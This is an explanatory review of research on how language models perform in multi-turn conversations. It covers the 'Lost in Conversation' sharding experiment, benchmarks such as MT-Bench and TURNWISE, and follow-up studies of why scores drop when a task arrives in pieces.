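A model gains points when it wins, and more points when its opponent is highly rated. Ratings can rank models that were never compared directly, provided they have faced some of the same opponents.

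Anthropic had the top rating in March 2026, at 1,503, followed by xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On the chess scale, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that users would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time, so the difference can be hard to notice in use.

A vote in the Arena can cover a whole live conversation, but users decide how long to continue and may vote after a single exchange. For example, Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations to compare model judges with Arena voters. The format may also discourage follow-up questions, because the next message goes to both models. A user who wants to ask about something in one reply has to word the question so that it makes sense to the other model too.

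### Are these benchmarks episodic?

Laban and colleagues argue that most multi-turn tests are episodic and overstate what models can do. In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of MT-Bench, MT-Bench-101 and MT-Eval, writing that these tests do not require a model to combine incomplete information from several turns. The table compares the benchmarks with the three assumptions behind episodic evaluation.

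| Benchmark | Is every turn self-contained? | Is the history supplied? | Does the score add up or average the turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Yes | No | Yes |
| MT-Eval | Yes | No, except in one experiment | Yes |
| MT-Bench-101 | Mostly | Yes | No, it takes the lowest |
| MultiChallenge | Yes | Yes | No, it grades one reply |
| SEQUOR | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena | The user decides | No | No, the user votes once |

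The criticism is largely correct about the first assumption. In all five benchmarks with fixed questions, a grader can nearly always determine the right reply as soon as the user sends a message. None of them contains anything like the gradual snowball problem, in which a reasonable answer at turn 4 becomes wrong at turn 5.

MT-Bench-101 comes closest. In some of its conversations, the user asks for a synonym "of the following word" without giving a word. One model made up a word and gave a synonym for it, and the judge gave that reply the lowest score. This tests whether a model answers too soon, which is also a danger in the snowball problem. But the conversation then continues from a supplied history with a good reply in place of the model's bad one, so the model never has to recover from its mistake.

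These tests require a model to combine information across turns. The dessert recipes depend on an allergy that the user mentioned several turns earlier, and SEQUOR's replies must satisfy instructions from different parts of the conversation. In MT-Eval's refinement tasks, each message adds a requirement to the earlier ones. Unlike in Laban and colleagues' experiment, each request is complete when the user makes it.

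The benchmarks differ more on the other two assumptions. Three of them leave the model's own replies in the history, and two do not average turn scores. Kwan and colleagues had already written single-turn counterparts for three of their four kinds of conversation, so the objection that episodic tests have none is also too broad.

The best model of its time scored only 41% on MultiChallenge, which hardly overstates its ability. The stronger form of the claim that these benchmarks overstate ability is that a model can do well on self-contained turns and still fail when a single task is split across several turns. Only a test that includes such tasks can settle that.

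### The same request with and without a conversation

Laban and colleagues took their translation results as a sign that models handle several turns well when each turn is a separate task. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *TURNWISE* that models often don't, at least for open-ended requests.

One benchmark builds on AlpacaEval, a collection of single requests, by adding earlier turns on related topics before each request, making conversations of up to eight user messages. In one, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks for a commentator's description of the final seconds of a championship game. The model can always answer the last request without the earlier turns. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so every model gets the same competent history.

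The model answers the final request twice, once with the conversation before it and once without. A judge, GPT-4.1, then picks the better reply. A win rate of 50% for the reply written with the conversation would mean that the earlier turns made no difference. A model that used them well could score higher. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's replies with GPT-4's single-turn replies. The table shows the results for seven of the ten models.

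| Model | Reply in conversation beats the model's own single-turn reply | Win rate against GPT-4, single turn | Win rate against GPT-4, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% | 69.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 16.3% | 18.7% |
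| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% |

Nine of the ten models scored below 50% against themselves. If the test includes one conversation for each of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the differences from 50% for GPT-5.2 and both Qwen models. The scores for GPT-5 Chat and the Olmo and Llama models are well outside that margin.

These losses are striking because the test seems favourable to the models. The request is complete, the history contains none of the model's own mistakes, and the judge grades only one reply. Episodic evaluation can therefore detect a drop in performance caused by conversation, as long as it compares each reply with the model's reply to a single-turn version of the same request.

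How much worse models appear to do in conversation depends on how their replies are judged. The comparison with GPT-4 corrects for model judges' preference for longer replies, but the comparison of a model with itself does not. The two sometimes disagree. GPT-4.1 lost to its own single-turn replies 58% of the time, yet its win rate against GPT-4 fell by less than a point. If models write shorter replies in the middle of a conversation, length alone could produce some of the losses. A reply that avoids repeating what came earlier might also look less thorough than one written from scratch, even if it suits the conversation better. Graf and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement, that a model's general ability largely determines how it does against GPT-4 and can hide a smaller effect of conversation. A judge's preference for its own style is less of a concern in the self-comparison,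 because the same model wrote both replies.

The quality of the earlier replies seems to matter little. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, the scores of six versions of Olmo 3 7B changed by about two points at most.

Graf and colleagues then tried to reduce the losses through training. They took real user requests, had GPT-4.1 write related or reworded requests to go before them, and added replies from stronger models. Further training on 10,000 of these conversations raised an early version of Olmo 3 7B's win rate against its own single-turn replies from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered its MMLU score from 66.7 to 61.4 and made it worse at following precise instructions. Training the model to prefer better replies over worse ones avoided most of this harm. With 20,000 added conversations, that method gave a win rate of 44.2%, compared with 35.0% without them, and an MMLU score of 68.0.

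Much of the improvement from the first kind of training may have little to do with conversation. In a follow-up experiment, training on a mixture of 10,000 synthetic conversations raised the model's win rate from 30.1% to 41.9%. Training on only the first turn of the same conversations still raised it to 40.2%. Against GPT-4's replies, training on the full conversations had a clearer advantage, with a win rate of 20.7% compared with 16.9% for the shortened ones.

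## How much do models lose when the same task arrives over several turns?

An evaluator can measure how much a model's score drops over several turns by giving it a complete task in one message, then giving it the same task piece by piece. Laban and colleagues did this with about 600 instructions and 15 language models in an experiment first published in May 2025. On average, the models' scores fell by 39% when the task arrived in pieces.

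### Cutting an instruction into shards

The instructions came from existing single-turn benchmarks. Laban and colleagues cut each one into shards, short messages that each reveal one piece of it. The five user messages in the gradual snowball conversation are an example. In their notation, an instruction $q$ contains a main intent $I$ and details $c_1, ..., c_m$ that together determine the correct answer, so $I(q) = [I, (c_1, ..., c_m)]$. A valid set of shards, $q' = [s_1, ..., s_k]$, has five properties:

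- It keeps all the information the task needs, so $I(q') = I(q)$.
- The first shard states the overall goal, such as finding out when Jay will be ready.
- The other shards make sense in any order.
- There are as many shards as possible, each with a single piece of information.
- The wording stays close to the original, without simplifying or interpreting it.

GPT-4o did most of the work of splitting the instructions into shards. It marked the separate pieces of information in each instruction, then rewrote them as messages a person might type. The researchers dropped any instruction with fewer than three pieces. To check the rest, they had a model attempt three versions ten times each: the original instruction, all the shards in one message, and the shards in shuffled order in one message. They rejected a set of shards if the average score on either sharded version fell below 80% of the average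 on the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining set by hand.

This process removes simple requests. Of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, only 45 produced usable shards. The results therefore apply to requests with several requirements.

### The simulated conversation

The experiment compares three conditions. In Full, the model receives the original instruction. In Concat, it receives all the shards as a bulleted list in one message. In Sharded, it receives them one at a time. Concat controls for the rewording. If a model does well in Full and Concat but badly in Sharded, the drop can't be due to the rewording.

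GPT-4o-mini plays the user in the Sharded condition. It sees every shard and the conversation so far, and it reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing the one that fits best. If the model under test asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user can answer that he makes 20 an hour. The model under test is not told that more details are coming.

GPT-4o-mini sorts each reply into one of seven categories, such as a clarifying question, a refusal or an answer attempt. If the reply is an attempt, GPT-4o-mini extracts the answer, and the original benchmark's method scores it. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user runs out of shards, and the best attempt counts.

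Two of the six tasks, writing a caption for a table and summarising documents, need no simulated user. In both, the model receives the next piece of material at each turn and must update its whole answer. For the other four tasks, the researchers inspected 200 conversations and judged about 98% of them valid, despite occasional mistakes by GPT-4o-mini.

### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

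A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Each model therefore attempted every instruction ten times in each condition. If run $i$ scores $S_i$ out of 100 and there are $N$ runs, the three measures are

$P = (S_1 + ... + S_N)/N$

$A = percentile_{90}(S)$

$U = percentile_{90}(S) - percentile_{10}(S)$

$P$ is average performance. $A$ is aptitude, or how well the model does in its better runs. $U$ is unreliability, the gap between its better and worse runs. Laban and colleagues calculate all three for each instruction, then average each one over instructions.

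The paper illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that attempts ten instructions ten times each. The model averages 90% when it gets each instruction in full and 60% when it gets the instruction in shards over several turns. Several different patterns of success and failure could produce that 60% average.

| | Always right | Right in some runs | Always wrong | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
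| Full instructions | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Shards, lost aptitude | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Shards, lost reliability | 0 | 9 (six or seven runs in ten) | 1 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Shards, some of both | 3 | 5 (six runs in ten) | 2 | 60 | 80 | 50 |

In the second row, the model can no longer do three of the tasks at all. In the third, it can still do all nine, but the user never knows whether a particular conversation will succeed. (For the last row, Laban and colleagues give an unreliability of 60, but their definition produces 50.)

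Aptitude and unreliability are coarse measures when a task is pass or fail. If a model gets an instruction right in two to eight runs out of ten, its aptitude and unreliability on that instruction are both 100. High aptitude therefore means only that the model sometimes succeeds. Unreliability also rises almost automatically when a model goes from nearly always right to right about half the time, whatever the reason.

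### What happened to the scores

The 15 models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in early 2025. The experiments simulated more than 200,000 conversations in total and cost about $5,000. For each task, the table gives the average of the published scores for all models and the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | What the model writes | All models: Full | Concat | Sharded | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: Full | Sharded |
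|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| Database | A database query | 88 | 81 | 36 | 93.9 | 34.9 |
| Actions | Commands for other software | 90 | 89 | 51 | 95.4 | 33.3 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 36 | 36 | 24 | 45.6 | 35.1 |
| Math | The answer to a word problem | 87 | 86 | 60 | 85.4 | 70.0 |
| Summary | A summary with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 | 29.3 | 23.6 |

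The 39% is a relative fall, not a fall of 39 percentage points. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divide the Sharded score by the Full score, then average the results. On Actions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 62 points, or 65% of its original score. On Summary it lost 6 points, or 19%. The average score across all models and tasks fell by about 27 points, from 67 to 40. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which does not match the averages in its results table.

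Laban and colleagues found that models scored lower when instructions arrived over several turns (Sharded) than when they arrived all at once (Full) in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task they tested. They write that every model got worse at every task, but Cohere's Command-A scored 27.7 on captions in Full and 27.9 in Sharded. The average fall for a model ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to just under 50% for OLMo-2 13B. GPT-4.1 lost 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36%, so being good at complete instructions gave little protection. Extra reasoning before each reply also gave little protection, since the two models that did this, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%.

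Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full scores, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss. This result partly reflects the study's design, because the researchers had already rejected shard sets on which a model did much worse in Concat. The effect of rewording also varies by task. On Code, models lost 21 points between Full and Sharded, and about 6 of those were already lost in Concat. The three weakest models kept 86% to 92% of their Full scores in Concat, but Llama 4 Scout, a stronger model, also kept only 91%.

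On Actions, some of the strongest models did worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, while the weaker Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0 to 71.0. The scoring may have contributed. An Actions instruction calls for several commands at once, such as playing 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the scorer checks for all of them in one reply. A model that answered each message with only the new command would fail even if its commands together did what the user wanted. This is conjecture, but it would help explain why models of similar ability scored so differently.

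When the instruction arrived over several turns, scores fell most on bad runs, which averaged about 15, compared with 53 when the model received the whole instruction at once. Unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 to 50. Good runs were still fairly good, with average aptitude falling from about 76 to 65, a drop that Laban and colleagues put at 16%. They describe this loss as minor, although 16% is larger than many gaps between competing models.

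The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The award committee praised its experimental design in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026). The committee had discussed concerns that the models were dated, but considered the method and conclusions still relevant to the best models of the time. The code is public in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* repository, so other researchers can run the test on newer models.

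### Does it matter how many pieces there are?

Few people reveal a request one fact at a time. An earlier study of public chatbot conversations, cited by Laban and colleagues, found that minor and severe omissions were equally common. To test whether splitting instructions so finely exaggerated the problem, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards to make versions with seven shards, then six, and so on down to one. The versions of each instruction differed only in the number of messages.

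| Number of shards | GPT-4o: aptitude | GPT-4o: unreliability | GPT-4o-mini: aptitude | GPT-4o-mini: unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 19 | 90 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 49 | 68 | 45 |
| 3 | 91 | 46 | 77 | 65 |
| 4 | 91 | 65 | 74 | 58 |
| 8 | 90 | 71 | 69 | 56 |

Splitting the instruction into two parts, or shards, was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of shards makes little difference and that only giving the whole instruction at once improves reliability. This fits GPT-4o-mini from three shards onwards, but it fits GPT-4o less well, because that model's unreliability rose from 49 with two shards to 71 with eight, almost as much as it had risen from one shard to two.

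The instructions in this test were also unusually complex. Most instructions in the main experiment had three to five shards, so half of an eight-shard instruction may contain as many requirements as a whole typical one. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that the decline would probably be more gradual with simpler instructions.

### Can less randomness make models reliable?

Since unreliability comes from variation between runs, an obvious remedy is to make the model less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. At a temperature of 0, it should always pick the most likely word. The main experiment used a temperature of 1.

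Laban and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 40 instructions at temperatures of 1, 0.5 and 0, with 20 runs each. In the Sharded condition, they also varied the simulated user's temperature. The table shows unreliability when the model and the simulated user had the same temperature.

| Condition | GPT-4o, temperature 1 | GPT-4o, temperature 0 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 1 | GPT-4o-mini, temperature 0 |
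|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Concat | 20.2 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 9.5 |
| Sharded | 41.0 | 29.7 | 49.8 | 30.5 |

Lowering the temperature nearly eliminated GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions, but left it at about 30 in conversation. Even at a temperature of 0, tiny rounding differences can change a word of the output. This seldom matters in a single reply, but in a conversation, one different word early on can lead the user to reveal a different shard next, which makes the two runs diverge further.

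Lowering the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user cut unreliability by more than a quarter for GPT-4o and by more than a third for GPT-4o-mini, so Laban and colleagues overstate their finding when they call a lower temperature ineffective in conversation. But part of this improvement came from making the simulated user more predictable, which is not possible with real people. When the user's temperature stayed at 1, lowering the model's temperature did not make GPT-4o-mini more reliable (its unreliability went from 49.8 to 51.0).

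### Do the results show that episodic tests overstate ability?

Laban and colleagues claim that episodic tests overstate ability, and they support this with a translation task in which neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did worse when the text arrived over several turns. The task used the first ten sentences of 30 German documents from a 2019 translation competition. The Concat condition, which put the five pairs of sentences in one message, gave BLEU scores of 38.5 and 43.4, close to those in the other conditions. Using longer documents or dividing them differently made no significant difference.

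The paper describes all the scores as within 10% of each other, but GPT-4o scored 14% higher turn by turn than with the whole document (40.9 against 35.9). With 30 documents and a measure as rough as BLEU, this difference could easily be noise, which suggests that a small loss would be hard to detect with this test.

The translation task shows that spreading a task over several turns need not hurt a model. A benchmark made of tasks like this can therefore miss the losses found in the other six. The translation result does not show whether, or by how much, existing episodic benchmarks overstate ability, because translation differs from the other six tasks in many other ways, including what counts as a good answer. Finding out would require testing the same models on episodic and gradual versions of the same tasks.

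The Summary task complicates the explanation, because it has almost the same structure as translation, yet the average score fell from 22 to 14. The first message contains the user's question and the required format. Each turn adds two documents, and the model then summarises everything it has received. Its reply at each turn does not depend on later documents, so the turns are self-contained in the sense used here.

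The two tasks differ partly in what the model has to do with its earlier work. A translator can leave the first two sentences alone and add the next two, but someone writing a summary of at most 300 words has to reconsider the whole text when new documents arrive. Laban and colleagues similarly suggest that models are most likely to struggle when each new piece changes the entire solution. If they are right, incomplete requests are only one cause of the problem, and a test with self-contained turns could still detect it. Graf and colleagues found that most models reply worse to a complete request when it follows other turns, which is consistent with this.

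Some benchmarks don't fit neatly into one category. Laban and colleagues took their Actions instructions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and they classify its separate multi-turn test as episodic because every turn has its own solution. But according to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), some conversations in the current version of that test leave out a value the model needs and supply it one turn later. The scoring ignores what the model does before the value arrives. A model gets no credit for asking for the value and loses marks for guessing it only if the guess affects a later turn, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model handles an incomplete request.

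### Is 39% too high or too low?

Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, not a measurement of ordinary conversations. Some features of the design make it harder than a real conversation. The simulated user is described in its instructions as lazy, never volunteers two facts at once, and rarely tells the model that an answer is wrong. A real user who saw "3 hours" might immediately object that Jay's snowballs are melting.

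Other features make the test easier. The first message always states the goal, and the user always supplies everything the model needs by the end. Real users may misunderstand a question, give up, or want something impossible. Laban and colleagues therefore think 39% probably underestimates how much models lose in practice. The experiment can't establish this, because it includes no real users, and it's unclear whether the simplifications that make the test easier outweigh those that make it harder.

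The best-attempt rule also favours the Sharded condition, because the conversation stops at the first correct answer and the model has no chance to abandon it later. How much the extra attempts help depends on the task. In the snowball problem, a correct early guess would have to anticipate the melting, but a model may recognise a well-known programming problem from its first line. *DistressBench* gives an idea of the possible effect on a very different task, responding to people in crisis. Models met another 13.5% of its criteria when they got credit for meeting a criterion at any turn instead of only the last.

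The models lost 39% despite the extra attempts, which strengthens the basic finding. But the extra attempts also make the exact figure harder to interpret, since a user may not know which of several answers is right. Later tests have often been stricter. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), for example, fixes the order of the shards and scores only the answer in the last reply.

A smaller concern is that the scorer may reject correct answers. *MT-OSC* (2026) found that the original method for marking GSM8K sometimes rejected correct answers when the number was not at the end of the reply. Laban and colleagues extract the answer from the reply before marking it, which should prevent most such errors. This step worked 98% of the time in the mathematics conversations they inspected.

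Their results also cover a limited range of tasks. All six tasks are in English and text only, and have answers that a program or model judge can score against a fixed standard. The results don't show whether models lose as much when helping to write a story, where there may be no correct answer.

### The same method on other tasks

Other researchers have since applied the method elsewhere, and the losses vary widely. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) splits 750 questions that require several facts, such as when a particular prince's father died, into shards. They kept the rule that the best attempt counts, but revealed the shards in a logical order and did not try to split each question into as many as possible.

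Without access to documents, the ten models tested averaged an F1 score of 23.0 in Full, 20.5 in Concat and 19.0 in Sharded. The total loss was 17%, less than half the loss Laban and colleagues found. More than half of that 17% came from the rewording. When the models could search a collection of documents, the average loss was 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, so the loss again came mainly from bad runs.

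Several turns can even be an advantage when the system searches for documents. With a simple keyword search, putting the shards in one message lowered the score by 11.7 points, because the reworded question retrieved fewer of the right documents. Spreading the same shards over several turns recovered 5.2 of those points, because each turn triggered a new search that could find documents missed earlier.

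Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, tested 13 models on questions about pictures and scored only the last reply. They conclude that splitting the question has a small and inconsistent effect, while splitting the picture into separate objects does much more harm. This is true of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose accuracy fell from 56% to 53% when the question was split and to 33% when the picture was split. But the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 41% to 14% when only the question was split.

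## Why do models do worse when a task arrives in pieces?

In one simulated conversation from Laban and colleagues, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. The model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant, and estimates their calories. Over the next five messages, the user explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins, that a mini pastry has a third of the calories of a normal one, and that a normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin 450. The model correctly calculates 40,000 calories for the rolls. After the last message, it calculates 45,000 for the muffins and gives that as its answer, but the correct total is 85,000.

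In this example, the model answered too early, kept its invented pastries for several turns and lost track of the total. It may also have read the last message as a question about muffins alone. Researchers have proposed each of these mistakes as an explanation for the drop in scores. The best evidence comes from experiments that change part of a conversation and measure the effect.

### Four behaviours that go with low scores

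Laban and colleagues searched the records of their main experiment for behaviors that might explain the losses. They found that models answered too early, wrote longer answers with each attempt, neglected information from the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies in general.

Laban and colleagues could study the timing of answers only on Code and Math, because on the other four tasks models usually attempted an answer from the first turn. The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They suggest that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, which conflict with what the user says later.

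The link between early answers and worse results is a correlation, because the models determined when to answer, and conversations with early answers may differ from the others in difficulty. The rule that a conversation ends at the first correct answer could also produce the pattern. Suppose a task has six shards and the model first answers at turn 3. If the answer is right, the conversation stops there, so the attempt falls at the end of a three-turn conversation. If it is wrong and the conversation continues to turn 6, the same attempt falls in the middle. Laban and colleagues describe timing as a share of the conversation's turns. If they counted only the turns that took place, every correct first attempt was "late" by definition.

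In another experiment, meant to discourage premature answers, GPT-4o was told that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average score on four tasks rose only from 59.1 to 60.2, with a gain of about 7 points on Code and a loss of 6 on Actions. This is weak evidence against premature answers as the main cause of the worse performance, because the hint may not have made the model wait much longer.

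The evidence that answers get longer over a conversation is also mixed. By the end of a conversation, answers on four tasks were 20% to 300% longer than when the same task arrived in a single message. Even correct Python functions were 27% longer. But only tasks with many shards can reach an eighth attempt, and such tasks may need longer answers anyway. The Summary task avoids this problem because every instruction has ten shards. Models largely kept to the task's 300-word limit when they received the whole instruction at once, but often exceeded it over several turns.

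The Summary task also provides the evidence about middle turns. The researchers assigned documents to turns at random, so documents from the middle should have been cited as often as any others. In summaries written at turn 8, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to documents from turns 2 and 3. Random assignment makes this the best supported of the four findings. However, it comes from one task, and models also overlook the middle of a single long prompt, so the pattern may have little to do with turns.

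To study the effect of long replies, Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, which rules out differences in difficulty. The runs with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and those with the longest scored 35.6. The length may not have caused the lower scores, since a model that is already confused may write more. Even if it did, 5 points would be only a small part of the 27-point average loss between Full and Sharded.

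### Repeating what the user has said

If models lose track of earlier messages, repeating those messages should help. Laban and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In Snowball, every new message repeats all the earlier ones. In Recap, the conversation runs as usual, then the user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists all the details again and asks for another try. The table shows average scores on Code, Database, Actions and Math.

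| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss between Full and Sharded. Snowball recovered 31% of it for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, although Laban and colleagues reported an improvement of 15% to 20%. Snowball is more practical because Recap depends on knowing which message is the last, and nobody knows that in a real conversation.

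The comparison between Recap and Concat is more informative. In both, a single message lists every detail of the task. Recap also gives the model another attempt and warns it that its earlier answers were wrong, yet its scores were 14 to 18 points lower. The list in Recap uses the simulated user's wording, but that rarely loses an important detail. The most likely reason for the difference is therefore the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. This supports the paper's advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and take the result to a new conversation.

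Systems that search for documents can also miss details from earlier messages if they base the search only on the latest one. When Handa and Azad added the user's earlier messages to the search query, average Sharded scores improved for six of seven search methods, but all seven still did worse in Sharded than in Full.

### The model's own earlier replies

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models stick to the reasoning in their earlier replies even after the user has contradicted it. They collected failed conversations about problems that the models usually solved when they had all the information, then used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each failure. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the failures to the models' earlier replies. Some of these replies contained errors that the model repeated, while others were reasonable at the time but misleading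 later, like "3 hours" in the snowball problem.

These percentages are one model's judgements after the fact. A failed conversation often contains a flawed early reply, but that doesn't prove the model would have succeeded without it. GPT-4o also rated final answers as about equally similar to the previous reply in successful and failed conversations. Relying on earlier work is therefore not harmful in itself, and presumably helps when that work is good.

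Chen and colleagues also studied conversations in which the user first states a complete problem with some wrong values, then corrects them one by one. Models had difficulty with these too. The first message already seemed complete, so waiting for more information would not have helped. Premature answers therefore can't be the only cause of failure.

A more direct test is to remove the model's earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 103 sharded mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues, replacing each earlier reply with a short placeholder and scoring only the last answer. Accuracy partly recovered. In one problem that a model then got right, it had originally invented a detail in an early reply and kept using it for several turns.

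Removing the model's earlier replies from the context had less consistent effects in 350 real conversations with chatbots. A model judge found that the quality of new replies fell for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B but stayed about the same for two other models. Users often refer to something the model said, and a model that can't see it may not know what they mean. But GPT-5 classified 36% of the messages after the first as new, self-contained requests, for which the earlier replies made little difference.

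Huang and colleagues also looked for replies that wrongly reused something from an earlier one. In one conversation, a user who had received code for one plotting method asked for another, and the model copied over a setting that belonged only to the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 found mistakes like this in 14% of GPT-5.2's replies. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the mistake disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. They conclude that the content of earlier replies causes such mistakes, not the length of the conversation. This is plausible, but the test could hardly have come out differently, since a model can't reuse content that has been removed.

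### Replacing replies with a neutral word

The largest experiment of this kind is in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by Li, Li and colleagues (2026). They ran five models on the six tasks from Laban and colleagues and scored only the last reply, from 0 to 1. All five models scored lower in Sharded than in Full, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest Full score but not the smallest gap.

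Li and colleagues then took 2,973 finished Sharded conversations, kept the user's messages, and replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged". When the same model wrote its last reply again, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 is statistically clear but is only about a seventh of the average gap of 0.186 between Full and Sharded.

The average combines large gains and losses. On the four tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores on Actions rose by 0.223, and all five models improved. Scores on Code fell by 0.133, and four of the five models did worse. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 across all tasks.

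The gain on Actions may arise because a model whose earlier replies contain no commands is more likely to list them all at the end, as the scorer requires. The loss on Code is harder to explain. Models may benefit from building on draft programs in their earlier replies, although they write good programs from scratch when they receive all the shards in one message. After a series of one-word replies, a model may also be more likely to give another short or incomplete one. Bai and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small model, which picked up the style of the replies they supplied.

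Even with the neutral replies, scores were still about 0.16 below Full. This suggests that a model's own replies are only part of the problem, but it doesn't show how large a part. Replacing every reply removes helpful work along with mistakes, so the 0.027 is the net effect of losing both. The replacement can also make the conversation incoherent, because the user's recorded messages may answer questions the model no longer appears to have asked.

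Shortening the conversation does not explain the gain. In 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 when the replacement was the single word.

### Would a second try have worked anyway?

A failed conversation may succeed on a second attempt by luck. To measure this, Li and colleagues also replayed 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with the history unchanged and had the model rewrite only the last reply. Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" gave an average score 0.358 higher than this unedited replay. The effect is much larger than 0.027 because the model had clearly done worse in these conversations than with the full instruction, so their scores had a lot of room to rise and little room to fall.

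To find out which replies lowered the final score, the researchers selected 237 conversations with clear losses, again from all five models, and edited one reply at a time. For each edit, they replaced the reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model generate all its later replies again to the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score.

That figure is easy to overinterpret because Li and colleagues tried about six edits per conversation, which gave each conversation several chances to improve. The conversations had also gone badly to begin with, so random variation was more likely to raise a score than lower it. In an average conversation, 32% of the edits helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. When the researchers ran the most influential edit from each of 60 conversations three times, 17 of the edits varied in the kind of effect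 they had, even at a temperature of 0.

The unedited replays give a better estimate of the edits' effect. For each edit to the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the researchers ran a second version that kept the original reply and had the model again rewrite everything after it. Edited conversations scored 0.085 higher on average than these unedited versions. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited version, 35 did worse and 127 did the same. Particular replies therefore cause some failures, at least for this model, but the control does not establish how many of the 63.7% would have improved by luck.

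An edit's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect, so deleting the most recent replies would not be a reliable remedy. Li and colleagues also looked for signs of harmful replies in Qwen3-14B's internal activity. Helpful edits tended to change that activity more than edits that had no effect, but no single measure worked across all the tasks they examined.

### Do models misunderstand the user?

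Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that answering early is sensible for a model that has learned to be helpful. They think models do worse because the model and the user misunderstand each other. For example, when Jay mentions the melting snowballs, he may mean that "3 hours" is wrong, but the model may take him to be accepting the answer and moving on.

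They divide a model's performance into working out what the user wants and then doing it:

$P(R | C) = P(R | I_1)P(I_1 | C) + P(R | I_2)P(I_2 | C) + ...$

Here $C$ is the conversation so far, $R$ is a reply, and $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ are the things the user might want. $P(I_1 | C)$ is the probability that the model settles on $I_1$, and $P(R | I_1)$ is the probability that it then gives reply $R$. Suppose a model understands Jay's problem in 60% of conversations, solves it 95% of the time when it does, and never gets the right answer when it doesn't. It will then be right $0.95 × 0.60 = 57\%$ of the time, even though its arithmetic has not become worse.

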